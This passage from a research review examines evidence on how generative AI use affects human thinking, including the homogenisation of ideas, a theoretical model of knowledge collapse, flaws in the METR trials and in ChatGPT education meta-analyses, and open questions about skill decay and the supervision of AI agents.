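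Using models from different companies might not restore the variety. Dolan also reports that Wenger and Kenett gave the same creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people and found that the chatbots' answers were much more alike than the people's.

### Rewarding originality

Doshi and Hauser did not pay writers for better or more original stories, so writers had little reason to depart from the model's ideas. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) tested whether a reward would change this. In one experiment, 200 people wrote short stories, and in another, 400 wrote pitches for a digital camera. Half of each group could use GPT-5 mini however they liked. Jo and Raghavan offered some participants a bonus for originality and others one for quality.

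The researchers used eleven measures of similarity because no single measure is standard. Seven were embedding models, and four compared words and phrases. Each text's similarity score depends on all the other texts in its group, which makes differences look more certain than they are in ordinary statistical tests, so the researchers corrected for this.

On the embedding measures, the model's first complete drafts were 43% more similar to one another than the texts people submitted, so people restored much of the variety by editing and asking for changes. But texts written with AI were still significantly more alike than texts written without it in 19 of 28 comparisons. Among people with AI, the originality bonus made the camera pitches more varied on six of the seven embedding measures, though still less varied than pitches by people working alone. Stories were also more varied with the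 bonus, but the difference was not significant.

People seeking the originality bonus kept using the model but copied less from it. When Jo and Raghavan rewarded originality in the camera experiment, the typical participant took 67% of their three-word phrases from the model, compared with 87% when the reward was for quality. However, only the most original texts earned the originality bonus, while anyone who met the standard could earn the quality bonus, so competition may explain part of the difference. Most employers and teachers probably reward quality more than originality, which suggests that ordinary use is closer to the quality condition, where texts were less varied.

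### Whether the similarity lasts

If people's ideas remain more alike after they stop using a model, the model may have changed how they think as well as what they hand in. *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested 61 students, about half of whom used GPT-4 for creative tasks on five consecutive days. The table shows how similar the students' ideas were when they listed unusual uses for everyday objects. A score of 1 would mean that the embedding model represented all the ideas as vectors pointing in the same direction.

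| Day | Did the ChatGPT group have ChatGPT? | ChatGPT group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 2–6, average | Yes | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 7 | No | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 30 | No | 0.39 | 0.33 |

Most of the gap disappeared as soon as the students stopped using ChatGPT. Liu, Zhou and colleagues emphasise the gap that remained on day 30, but this result comes from a single task, listing uses for a sponge. The gap was twice as large on day 30 as on day 7, which is odd if it was left over from using ChatGPT three weeks earlier. By another measure, the spread of ideas, the groups hardly differed on day 7. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that similarity persists, but they call this evidence preliminary because few studies have tested it.

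Nobody can yet use these experiments to predict how variety will change over years. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that earlier studies covered only a few fixed combinations of models, tasks and users.

### Science and everyday language

Evidence about variety over longer periods comes mainly from science. Riva and colleagues describe a study by Hao and colleagues of 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who adopted AI tools published more and received more citations, but research that used AI concentrated on a narrower range of topics, those with plenty of data. The study covers several generations of AI, so it provides little evidence about chatbots in particular.

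It also can't establish that AI narrowed anyone's interests. AI tools need data, so scientists who already worked on data-rich topics had more reason to adopt them, and this alone could make research that used AI look narrower. If AI did cause the change, it probably did so differently than in the writing experiments. The writers borrowed a model's ideas, whereas scientists may have chosen questions that their tools could answer.

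In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) review evidence on how LLMs affect language, perspectives and reasoning. When researchers had LLMs polish Reddit posts, news articles and personal essays, the texts became more alike in complexity, and it became harder to predict the author's age, gender, politics or personality from them. Sourati and colleagues worry about a feedback loop in which people absorb the models' style and companies then train new models on what those people write.

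They acknowledge that some standardisation is useful because it can make communication easier, protect privacy and reduce prejudice against people who write in a nonstandard dialect. But it could also hide information, such as changes in grammar that can be an early sign of Alzheimer's disease.

Their evidence that people's expression has become more alike is stronger than their evidence that people's thinking has. Someone who asks a model to polish an essay may hold the same opinions as before, and readers couldn't tell this from the essay alone. To show that people's thinking has become more alike, researchers have to test them without the model, as Liu, Zhou and colleagues did.

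### How shared knowledge could collapse

A group could also lose knowledge that its members share. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, presents a mathematical model of how this could happen when everyone acts sensibly.

In the model, a good decision requires two kinds of knowledge. A saver needs general knowledge, such as how bonds work, and knowledge of her own circumstances, such as how much risk she can take. When she studies investing, she learns about both. She also adds a little to the general knowledge available to others, much as a programmer does by posting the solution to a rare bug on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website. But her contribution is too small to benefit her noticeably, so she ignores it when deciding how much to study.

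Now she uses an AI system to find out which investments suit her circumstances. She has less to gain from studying, so she studies less. Her decision is at least as good as before, but she contributes less to what everyone else can learn.

General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. Acemoglu and colleagues measure the stock of it by its precision, *X*, which is higher when people are less uncertain. If *C* is what people contribute in one period and *D* is how much the world changes, the stock in the next period, *X′*, satisfies 1/*X′* = 1/(*X* + *C*) + *D*. For example, if *X* and *C* are both 1 and *D* is 0.5, the stock stays at 1. If people then permanently halve their contributions, the stock falls, but only to about 0.78.

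A collapse therefore requires contributions to keep falling. They keep falling in the model because knowledge of one's own circumstances is worthless without general knowledge. The saver can't use what she knows about how much risk she can take if nobody knows which investments are risky. As general knowledge shrinks, the next generation gains less from studying, so it studies less and passes on even less.

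Whether this spiral reduces general knowledge to zero depends on how strongly people's effort responds to the rewards for learning, which economists call the elasticity of effort. With an elasticity of 1, a 10% smaller reward reduces effort by 10%, and with an elasticity of 5, it reduces effort by about 41%. When little general knowledge is left, the effort needed to keep it from shrinking further is proportional to *X*², while the effort people choose is proportional to *X* raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 4, chosen effort shrinks faster than the effort needed, and a small stock of knowledge disappears.

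Even then, a society that starts with enough general knowledge keeps some of it unless AI advice passes a certain level of accuracy, beyond which knowledge collapses from any starting point. If the elasticity is below 4, general knowledge does not collapse, but more accurate advice still reduces it. Acemoglu and colleagues find that moderately accurate advice can leave people better off in the long run while very accurate advice leaves them worse off, so they suggest that regulators might deliberately make advice less precise.

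An elasticity above 4 is a very strong response, and the threshold of 4 depends on how closely learning for oneself is tied to contributing to general knowledge. If contributions rise only with the square root of effort, the elasticity has to exceed 8. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model has no overlapping generations and argues that including them would change its main stability results.

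The basic model also assumes that AI adds no general knowledge. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI produce a fixed amount of it, general knowledge no longer falls to zero, though better AI advice still reduces it. But the same technical progress would probably improve both AI's advice and its discoveries, and AI systems already produce new, checkable results in mathematics. Total knowledge could then grow even as people contributed less to it.

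AI can also teach people general knowledge directly. It seems to have done so in Contractor and Reyes's experiment, although they asked their students to learn about a topic rather than make a decision.

Acemoglu and colleagues find that better sharing of human knowledge always helps, but who does the sharing may matter. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, a later theoretical paper by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, concludes that replacing specialised local systems with one global AI system makes learning worse in at least one respect.

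Researchers could test the collapse model by measuring the elasticity of learning effort. They could randomly vary how accurate people's AI advice is, record how much they study, and later test their general knowledge without AI. Acemoglu and colleagues describe their analysis as purely theoretical and cite no measurement of this elasticity. They do cite studies finding that activity fell on Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release, and that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. These findings fit one step of the argument, but they don't establish that people know less. Some of the missing Stack Overflow questions may have repeated ones that others had already answered.

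### A model of people and AI changing together

In the collapse model, general knowledge can disappear even if nobody becomes less able to learn. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) instead models changes in ability. Its variables are fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), crystallised knowledge (what a person has learned) and machine capability.

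In their equations, roughly, reasoning gains a fixed amount each year plus an amount proportional to knowledge, and loses a share of its current level. Knowledge changes in the same way, except that its proportional gain depends on reasoning. Machine capability rises quickly to a ceiling that depends partly on human reasoning and knowledge. AI can increase or reduce both losses and both proportional gains. These effects grow as machines become more capable, reaching half their maximum when machine and human capability are equal.

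The outcome depends on the balance between these effects. The table shows the long-run changes, in points on an IQ-style scale, if AI makes reasoning fade up to 50% faster but also helps people turn reasoning into knowledge.

| Maximum increase in reasoning's support for knowledge | Change in reasoning | Change in knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −5.8 | −4.1 |
| 70% | −2.1 | +3.4 |
| 120% | +2.3 | +12.2 |

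The same harm to reasoning can therefore lead to decline, a mixed result or improvement. The model also has a tipping point, beyond which no stable level of knowledge remains. If AI weakens only the support that reasoning gives to knowledge, the model reaches this point only when AI's maximum effect is about 1.2 times as large as the original support. This is a strong assumption, because it means that AI at full strength would make reasoning hinder knowledge instead of supporting it.

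Jolakoski and colleagues chose a range of values for AI's effects rather than estimating them from data, so none of these outcomes is a forecast. The model also represents a single average person, so it can't show whether people's ideas become more alike.

One way to test it is to estimate how much a person's reasoning this year contributes to their knowledge next year, and whether using AI changes that contribution. Researchers could do this by testing the same people's reasoning and knowledge every year, ideally after randomly assigning some of them to use AI. Jolakoski and colleagues suggest following students or professionals who work with AI, but say they know of no multi-year record of how people's abilities change with sustained use.

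## Why the studies do not settle the question

Many of the studies so far were small. Larger ones would give more precise estimates, but some problems would remain however many people took part.

### People who refuse to work without AI

To measure AI's effects, researchers need some people to work without it, and people willing to do so are getting harder to recruit. The best-documented case is METR's research on software developers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial, in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or prohibit AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to reduce the time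 they needed by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By February 2026, its estimates were the reverse of the first trial's. Tasks took 18% less time with AI among the returning developers and 4% less among the new ones, though both estimates are also consistent with no effect. But METR (2026) considers these results unreliable. More developers than before said they would not want to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Among participants, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

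METR thinks the missing developers and tasks make AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the others. The average saving is 25%. If she doesn't submit three of the five tasks that AI would speed up, the average saving on the remaining seven is about 14%.

This bias arises only if developers can tell which tasks AI would speed up, and the developers in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. Using data that METR published, the blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found a time saving of 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the others. Developers therefore seem to have some ability to predict where AI will help, though TFD chose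 the one-hour cut-off partly because it gave a large difference. As a rough illustration, not a best guess, TFD calculates that if half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled those with the largest savings, the overall saving would rise from 6% to about 20%.

METR measured speed, but refusals to go without AI can also distort studies of skill. The people least willing to spend three months without a model may be those who depend on it most. If they have also lost the most skill, a study without them will underestimate the loss. Refusals could lead studies to underestimate both how useful and how harmful AI is.

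People who quit after being assigned to work without a model can create the opposite bias. If those who struggle most leave, the rest of the comparison group will be unusually able, and the model group will look worse. The uneven exclusions in Liu and colleagues' first fraction experiment may have exaggerated the loss in the same way.

### Comparison groups that use models anyway

Other participants agree to work without a model and then use one. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people use ChatGPT in studies on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit and pay participants. The researchers matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly to 712,930 study submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68% of these people had used ChatGPT on a study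 at least once, but they used it for only 1% of submissions, and 5% of the people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The true share could be higher, because about three quarters of the group regularly used other AI services that the researchers could not see. It could also be lower for Prolific as a whole, since many of its participants use ChatGPT less often.

Other estimates are higher. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026) used keystroke records from three Prolific studies with 928 participants to identify about 9% who had apparently pasted or otherwise outsourced their answers. In a mid-2025 survey about drones, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found suspected AI use in under 10% of responses on Prolific but over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Both papers looked at written answers, which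 are easy to paste from a chatbot, so these figures may not apply to other tasks.

AI agents could also complete entire studies by themselves, as *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) warns. This still seems rare on most recruitment websites, but Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study in which about 16% of responses from one company may have come from chatbots.

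Secret use of a model distorts a study's results more on the final test than during practice. If 9% of a comparison group secretly practised with a model, a true difference of 0.45 standard deviations would shrink to about 0.41. At 1%, the change would be negligible. The people Asher and colleagues flagged scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others. If 9% of one group cheated that successfully on the final test and nobody in the other group did, the first group's average would rise by about 0.14, enough to hide most of the 0.20 loss in Liu and colleagues' second experiment. Cheating may well be uneven, because people who have just practised with a model may be more inclined to open another. It seems to have been uneven on the first test by Contractor and Reyes.

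Participants risk little by using AI in studies that ban it. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 AI-assisted submissions with recorded payment decisions in studies that explicitly banned AI, and the researchers running those studies had paid for all of them. Asking people not to use AI may still help. Xu and Malkin detected no AI use among 50 Prolific participants whom they had asked to avoid it, although AI use had been low to begin with.

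A bigger problem is that most participants have already been using models for some time. Sehgal and colleagues surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers in July 2026, and about 63% used ChatGPT at least weekly. If researchers give half of such a group a model for ten minutes, they measure the effect of ten more minutes of use. If years of use had already made everyone worse at fractions, the experiment could not detect the decline, because both halves would start out worse.

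### Models that change before the results appear

The table lists the models used in some of the main studies, starting with the oldest.

| Study | Published | What researchers measured | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | 2025 | Customer support | A version of GPT from 2020–2021 |
| Bastani and colleagues | 2024 | Maths exam | GPT-4 |
| Kestin and colleagues | 2025 | Physics learning | GPT-4 |
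| Kosmyna and colleagues | 2025 | Essays and brain connectivity | GPT-4o |
| Bean and colleagues | 2026 | Medical choices | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ |
| Shaw and Nave | 2026 | Following wrong answers | GPT-4o |
| Cheng and colleagues | 2026 | Views of a personal conflict | GPT-4o in the live chats |
| Shen and Tamkin | 2026 | Programming quiz | GPT-4o |
| Contractor and Reyes | 2026 | Knowledge tests and essays | Mostly GPT-4o |
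| Becker and colleagues | 2025 | Programming speed | Mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet |
| Autor and colleagues | 2026 | Patent drafting and correction | InFlow, later with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Liu and colleagues | 2026 | Fractions and reading | GPT-5 |
| Maier, Schwabe and colleagues | 2026 | Fractions | GPT-OSS-120B |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | 2026 | Decisions | GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 |
| *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* | 2026 | Declining to answer | Step 3.5 Flash |
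| Liu, Guo and colleagues | 2026 | Essays | Qwen3.5 |

Seven of these 16 studies used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. By December 2026, the strongest public models were Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

Some findings, especially those about people following wrong answers, might not hold for better models. If a model is wrong on 20% of questions and people adopt four fifths of its errors, they end up with its wrong answers on 16% of questions. If a newer model is wrong on only 2%, people can adopt its wrong answers on at most 2% of questions, even if they stop checking altogether, though the remaining errors might be harder to spot or do more damage. A model that generated better questions might also prevent some of the misunderstandings in Bean and colleagues' medical trial.

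The slowdown in METR's first trial may already be out of date. Partly from talking to developers, METR thinks AI probably sped them up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. The estimates for the original group and the ten developers who returned differ greatly, but their plausible ranges overlap slightly. The missing tasks also make the second estimate hard to interpret.

Better models might make the loss of practice worse. If Shen and Tamkin are right that developers learn by fixing errors, a model that wrote working code on the first attempt would leave its users fewer errors to learn from. But it would probably also explain the code better, which could help people who asked for explanations. Better models might therefore widen the gap between people who use them to learn and people who use them to avoid the work.

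Some evidence suggests that better models matter less than one might expect, but it has other possible explanations. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies of programmers' productivity published from 2022 to 2025. The average gain settled at about 0.33 standard deviations and did not grow as newer studies were added. However, a running average changes slowly because it includes all the earlier studies. The gain was also much larger in laboratories (0.73) than in open-source projects (close to zero), so a shift towards realistic settings could have hidden the benefit of better models.

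### Averages of different questions

A meta-analysis can make up for small samples, but its average means little if the studies measured different things. Two meta-analyses published in 2025 reported large benefits from ChatGPT in education. Deng and colleagues combined 62 studies and found an average gain of 0.70 standard deviations. Yan and colleagues criticised this analysis for confusing performance with learning. Wang and Fan combined 51 studies, many of them the same, and found a gain of 0.87 in learning performance.

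*Humanities and Social Sciences Communications* retracted Wang and Fan's paper on 22 April 2026, less than a year after publishing it. According to the journal's *Retraction Note*, Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic had raised concerns about discrepancies in the analysis, and the editor no longer had confidence in the paper's conclusions. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)* describes numerous mistakes in the data that Wang and Fan took from the original studies. *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* finds that the evidence of a benefit disappears after correcting for publication bias, which arises when studies with favourable results are more likely to be published.

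The original studies had problems too. In *Color Me Confounded*, Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) checked whether each comparison in the two meta-analyses gave both groups the same teaching methods apart from ChatGPT, the same practice for the test and the same amount of time. Only 6 of the 63 comparisons in Deng and colleagues' analysis clearly met all three conditions, as did only 3 of the 46 they assessed from Wang and Fan's. The most common reason for falling short was missing information. Counting the unclear cases as meeting the conditions raises the totals to 43 and 29.

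These conditions matter because a lesson with ChatGPT often includes other things that could help students. If one group gets feedback from ChatGPT and the other gets no feedback at all, the experiment can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of feedback. Weidlich (2025) warns that this may make such results uninterpretable. In seven of the comparisons Deng and colleagues analyzed, students in the ChatGPT group could use it on the final test. In one of these, they translated a text with ChatGPT while the control group translated it by hand.

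The measured gain depends heavily on whether students can use AI during the test. When Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues combined ten studies of people learning to program, the average gain was 0.76 standard deviations where students could use AI in the exam. Where they could not, the average difference was −0.06, with a plausible range from −0.36 to 0.24. The overall average of 0.14 combines assisted and unaided performance, so it is not an estimate of either.

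Later meta-analyses are also hard to reconcile. *A Meta-Analysis of ChatGPT's Influence on Learning Achievement* (Doo and Park, 2026) reports a moderate benefit across 22 publications from 2022 to 2024, a period that overlaps with the two disputed analyses. The average gain of 0.19 that Contractor and Reyes calculated (plausible range 0.08 to 0.29) is better evidence of a benefit, but it comes partly from special tutoring systems.

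An average also depends on which tools researchers choose to study. Suppose a tutor that gives hints raises students' unaided scores by 0.3 standard deviations and a chatbot that gives answers lowers them by 0.3. The average would be a gain of 0.1 if two thirds of equally weighted studies tested the tutor and a loss of 0.1 if two thirds tested the chatbot, and neither average would help a school choose between the two.

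### Who holds the records and pays for the research

Companies hold years of records of how people use their models, but outside researchers usually can't see them unless a company or its users share them. Sharma and colleagues had access to Anthropic's records, but even they could not follow individual users over time.

Sehgal and colleagues got around this by asking users directly. They approached 767 people who had donated their ChatGPT histories to an earlier study, and 425 agreed to also share their Prolific records. Such donations let researchers follow the same person for years and link their use of a model to other information, such as test scores. However, people choose whether to donate. Those who withheld their Prolific records used ChatGPT about as often as those who shared them, which is reassuring, but people who never donated a chat history may differ.

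Companies also pay for or help run some of the main studies. For example, Google employees co-wrote the patent study, Anthropic employees co-wrote Shen and Tamkin's paper, and McGraw Hill employees co-wrote the ALEKS study. The study described by Retraction Watch was funded by Prolific, had a Prolific researcher as its lead author, and relied on Prolific's own chatbot detector. By contrast, Middlebury College funded Contractor and Reyes, and Sehgal and colleagues' funders included private foundations and the Pennsylvania Department of Health.

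A study's funding does not reliably predict its result. Shen and Tamkin found one of the largest losses, while Contractor and Reyes found a gain. The greater concern is that a company can decide which questions to study with its data and whether anyone else can check the results. TFD could reanalyse METR's trial because METR released the data, but a company cannot simply publish its users' private conversations.

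### How large a loss would matter

Even with perfect data, people could disagree about whether a loss was large enough to worry about, because there is no agreed threshold. The loss of 0.20 standard deviations in Liu and colleagues' second experiment is small by the usual convention. But Contractor and Reyes cite a review of 747 randomised trials in education in which the median effect was 0.10. By that standard, the loss would cancel the benefit of two typical programmes. The comparison is imperfect because Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, and the loss may have faded soon after.

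Without a threshold for how large a loss would matter, it is also unclear what counts as evidence of safety. The result for the plain assistant tested by Maier, Schwabe and colleagues is compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.3 standard deviations to a gain of about 0.15. This would reassure someone who worries only about a loss of 0.4 or more, but not someone who worries about a loss of 0.1, which the result cannot rule out.

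The threshold at which a decline should cause concern surely depends on the skill. A slight decline in adults' ability to divide fractions by hand might not matter, but an equally slight decline in doctors' ability to find precancerous growths could lead to deaths. If people choose the threshold after seeing the results, they can make almost any finding look alarming or harmless.

### Whether to act before the question is settled

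*A Narrow Review of the Research on AI's Negative Impacts*, a post by alexbaxter1 on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls each finding preliminary but argues that together they suggest people may be moving away from independent judgment. If so, the post says, policymakers should take the shift seriously. Its evidence includes Gerlich's survey, the EEG study, and Barcaui's trial, in which students who had studied with ChatGPT scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

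Neither Gerlich's survey nor the EEG study can show that AI caused a lasting loss, so together these studies make a weaker case for harm than they might seem to. Barcaui's trial and the experiments that took a model away from people are much better evidence of harm, though those experiments mostly cover the minutes after people stopped using it.

A stronger argument for acting now is that a precaution can be worthwhile even if the harm is unlikely. If a measure costs $1 and would prevent a loss of $20, it pays for itself on average when the chance of that loss is above 5%. Waiting also has a drawback, because today's pupils will have left school before anyone can complete a ten-year study of them. The argument supports measures like the feedback that Maier, Schwabe and colleagues tested, which takes little to provide and leaves people free to use the model. It is weaker for a ban on models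 in all coursework, which could also prevent gains like those Contractor and Reyes found.

Acting early on weak evidence can also mean promoting AI too soon. Wang and Fan suggested that governments introduce policies to promote ChatGPT in universities and secondary schools, according to Government Technology (2026). A ministry that followed this advice in 2025 would have based its policy on an analysis that the journal withdrew the following spring. A ministry that banned ChatGPT because of the EEG study would also have relied on weak evidence. While the effects are this uncertain, measures that schools and employers can easily reverse are safer than either policy.

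## What has not been measured, and which research programmes are missing

Schools and employers can choose policies that are easy to reverse, but they will know when to reverse them only if someone measures the right outcomes for long enough. The table shows how long researchers have followed people, from their first use of a language model in a study to the last test. "Weeks" covers anything from a day to about two months. "Observed only" means researchers had data but did not randomly assign who used a model. "Empty" means none of the studies described so far measured the outcome over that period, though other studies may have.

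| Outcome | Same session | Weeks | Months | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a model's errors | Experiment | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Beliefs | Experiment | Experiment | Experiment | Empty |
| Knowledge | Experiment | Experiment | Observed only | Empty |
| Skill | Experiment | Experiment | Experiment | Observed only |
| Persistence | Experiment | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Basic abilities | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
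| Variety of ideas | Experiment | Experiment | Empty | Observed only |

The table leaves out surveys that questioned people only once, because they can't show what changed over time. It also leaves out the colonoscopy studies, which did not involve language models, and the brain recordings, which measured connectivity rather than ability.

Experiments cover six of the seven outcomes within a session, four over weeks, two over months and none over years. Even these counts overstate how long participants used a model. The experiments on beliefs are in the "months" column because Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people long after a single conversation. Skill is the only outcome for which people in an experiment used a model for months, as the patent lawyers in Autor and colleagues' study did. The two entries under "years" come from maths records and from comparisons of essays and artworks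 made before and after AI tools became common. Neither set of data tracks the same people from before they started using a model.

The empty cell for same-session tests of basic abilities matters little, because nobody expects an hour with a chatbot to change someone's working memory. The empty cells for following a model's errors and for persistence matter more, because both could easily change with habit. After a month, people might have learned which answers to distrust, or they might have stopped checking.

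Education research has the same pattern. The March edition of *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), a review by Stanford University's AI Hub for Education, found 20 papers with strong evidence of cause and effect and noted that much of the research concerned adults, artificial conditions and short-term outcomes. The November edition (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026) found 52 such papers in a collection of 1,686. Where learning gains lasted, researchers had checked only three days to a week later, so these studies still do not show whether gains last longer.

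### Cohorts followed for years

A cohort study, which tests the same people repeatedly, could show whether people who hand much of their thinking to models for five or ten years come to reason or remember differently from similar people who do not. Cash and colleagues list this as an open question, and also ask whether the answer differs between skills, knowledge and basic abilities. The maths records can't show whether individuals change in this way, because different students took the tests each year.

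Cohort studies can miss a decline in reasoning because people tend to do better on a test they have taken before. If familiarity adds 3 points and someone's reasoning has fallen by 2, their score rises by 1. Jolakoski and colleagues also list ageing, differences between generations and people dropping out as problems. Reasoning about unfamiliar problems tends to decline from early adulthood, so a fall between the ages of 30 and 40 would not by itself show that AI was responsible. Comparing heavy and light users of the same age, tested equally often, would address much of this, but would not rule out that weaker reasoners choose to use models more. Cohorts that began before late 2022 are especially valuable because they have scores from before their members could use ChatGPT.

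Researchers would also need to record what people use models for, since an hour spent asking for explanations may have a different effect from an hour spent copying answers. *PAUSE* (Alam, 2026) describes several questionnaires on dependence on AI, and a measure by Padmakumar and colleagues that uses logs of people's work to estimate how much of the effort they handed over. Padmakumar and colleagues validated the measure with 40 developers on programming tasks, which does not show whether it would work in a study that followed schoolchildren for a decade.

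### Children who have never worked without a model

Almost everyone in the experiments so far learned to read, write and calculate before language models were widely available. Even the teenagers in Bastani and colleagues' maths experiment had already had years of schooling. Researchers could study young children to find out whether they acquire these skills at all if a model is available from the start, and whether using one is especially harmful or helpful at certain ages.

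It would be unwise to assume that results for twenty-year-olds hold for seven-year-olds. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports on two studies of AI tutors involving the same researcher. One found tentative evidence that a little maths practice with AI might help struggling middle schoolers, while the other found that an AI assistant made college students less engaged and lowered their grades. The tutors also differed, so age may not explain the opposite results.

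In Getting Down to Facts' *Q&A*, Chris Agnew, who co-wrote both editions of the Stanford review, says there is very little research on AI in early childhood. Studying how it affects children as they grow up will take years. Children who started school in England in September 2022, weeks before ChatGPT's release, will not reach Year 9 (ages 13 to 14) until 2031. By then it may be hard to find similar children who have not used a language model to compare them with.

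Local policies already differ enough for a useful comparison. According to Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026), New York City and Los Angeles have moved to restrict generative AI in classrooms, while Miami-Dade has given Google's Gemini to more than 105,000 high school students. Comparing these districts would be rough, since children can use a chatbot at home and the districts differ in many other ways. It would also require testing the children before and after the policies changed.

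### Skill decay, refresher training and recovery

How fast experienced professionals lose a skill when a model does the work, and how much practice maintains it, remains open. Cash and colleagues ask whether people who started out more skilled lose less, and how often they would need refresher training. The patent study tested lawyers' unaided work only at the end, and the mix of patients in the Polish colonoscopy study may have changed, so neither gives a reliable rate of decline. Neither included refresher training.

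The rate at which a skill decays determines how often people need refreshers. If a skill loses a fixed share *r* of its current level each month, it will have lost a share *L* after ln(1 − *L*)/ln(1 − *r*) months. Suppose a hospital will accept a 10% loss. Its doctors need a refresher about every five months if they lose 2% a month, or about every two months if they lose 5%. The hospital can't choose sensibly between these schedules without an estimate of *r*, which probably differs between reading a scan, planning a treatment and noticing that a model has made a mistake.

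How serious a loss is depends on how quickly people recover after they stop using a model. A loss that takes months of retraining to repair could be dangerous if a system fails without warning, while one that disappears overnight or after an afternoon's practice is a nuisance. Liu and colleagues' participants did worse at fractions immediately after losing access to GPT-5, but the study did not retest them the next day. *When ChatGPT is gone* retested students after they stopped using ChatGPT and concluded that their ideas were still more alike than the control group's a month later, though the difference was much smaller than during use. However, those students had used ChatGPT for only five days.

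Researchers could retest people after a rest, and again after practice. If scores returned to normal without practice, the original drop would look more like a problem of motivation or adjustment than a lost skill. If people needed practice, researchers could compare how long they took to recover the skill with how long beginners take to learn it. Recovery can't be measured in people who never acquired the skill, which is another reason to study children separately.

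### People supervising AI agents

Most experiments on whether people follow a model's errors used single questions with a single answer. People who supervise an AI agent have a harder job, because the agent may take hundreds of steps, and an early mistake can affect everything after it.

Differences in how well people catch errors could matter a great deal over a long task. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps and makes a serious error on 0.5% of them. If errors are independent, about 63% of its tasks will contain at least one. A supervisor who catches 80% of errors will miss none in about 82% of tasks, compared with about 55% for a supervisor who catches 40%.

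It is unclear how often people catch language models' mistakes in real work. Friedman and colleagues' participants only had to say whether each of 15 answers was correct, and nearly half were wrong. Someone supervising a reliable agent might see no mistakes for days, which makes it harder to stay alert. Shao and colleagues had freelancers work with agents on realistic tasks, but they scored the finished documents, and you can't tell from a good document whether the worker corrected the agent's mistakes or the agent made none.

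A suitable study would plant errors at different points in long tasks and record whether people noticed them, how long they took and whether they could repair the damage. It would then repeat the test after people had worked with the agent for months. Riva and colleagues suspect that the abilities needed to supervise or replace AI systems may be among the first to erode as agents do more of the work. They also predict that teams will suffer more during outages if shared AI tools have replaced their own practice or written records. Both ideas are untested. Testing the second would require studying whole teams, because one colleague who still knows how to do the job may be enough to keep the team working.

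### Users outside rich, English-speaking countries

None of the main studies described so far took place in a low-income country, though some of the most informative experiments took place in Turkey, Argentina and China. Walker and colleagues found that 13 of the 28 new studies of students were from outside the United States. The AI Hub for Education's *Impact* catalogue lists 172 papers on randomised trials, including one on a large trial in rural China.

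Results from richer countries may not apply to poorer ones, because the effect of a model depends on what it replaces. Kestin and colleagues' physics tutor was compared with a well-designed university class. The same tutor might help students far more where there is no physics teacher, even if they used it carelessly.

Models may also be less accurate in languages with less text to train on. If the gains and losses in Shaw and Nave's first study held, a model that was right 90% of the time in English would raise people's accuracy by 21 points, but only by 13 in a language where it was right 70% of the time, assuming people trusted it equally in both. Researchers could test that assumption by running the same experiment in both languages.

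### Trials under way

Several trials have begun or are about to begin, all of them in schools.

| Trial | Size | Main outcomes | Who is responsible | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Leap, Estonia | Nearly 20,000 students aged 16–18 | Standardised tests, motivation, persistence, learning strategies | University of Tartu, with Stanford and OpenAI | Several months, with findings due in 2026 |
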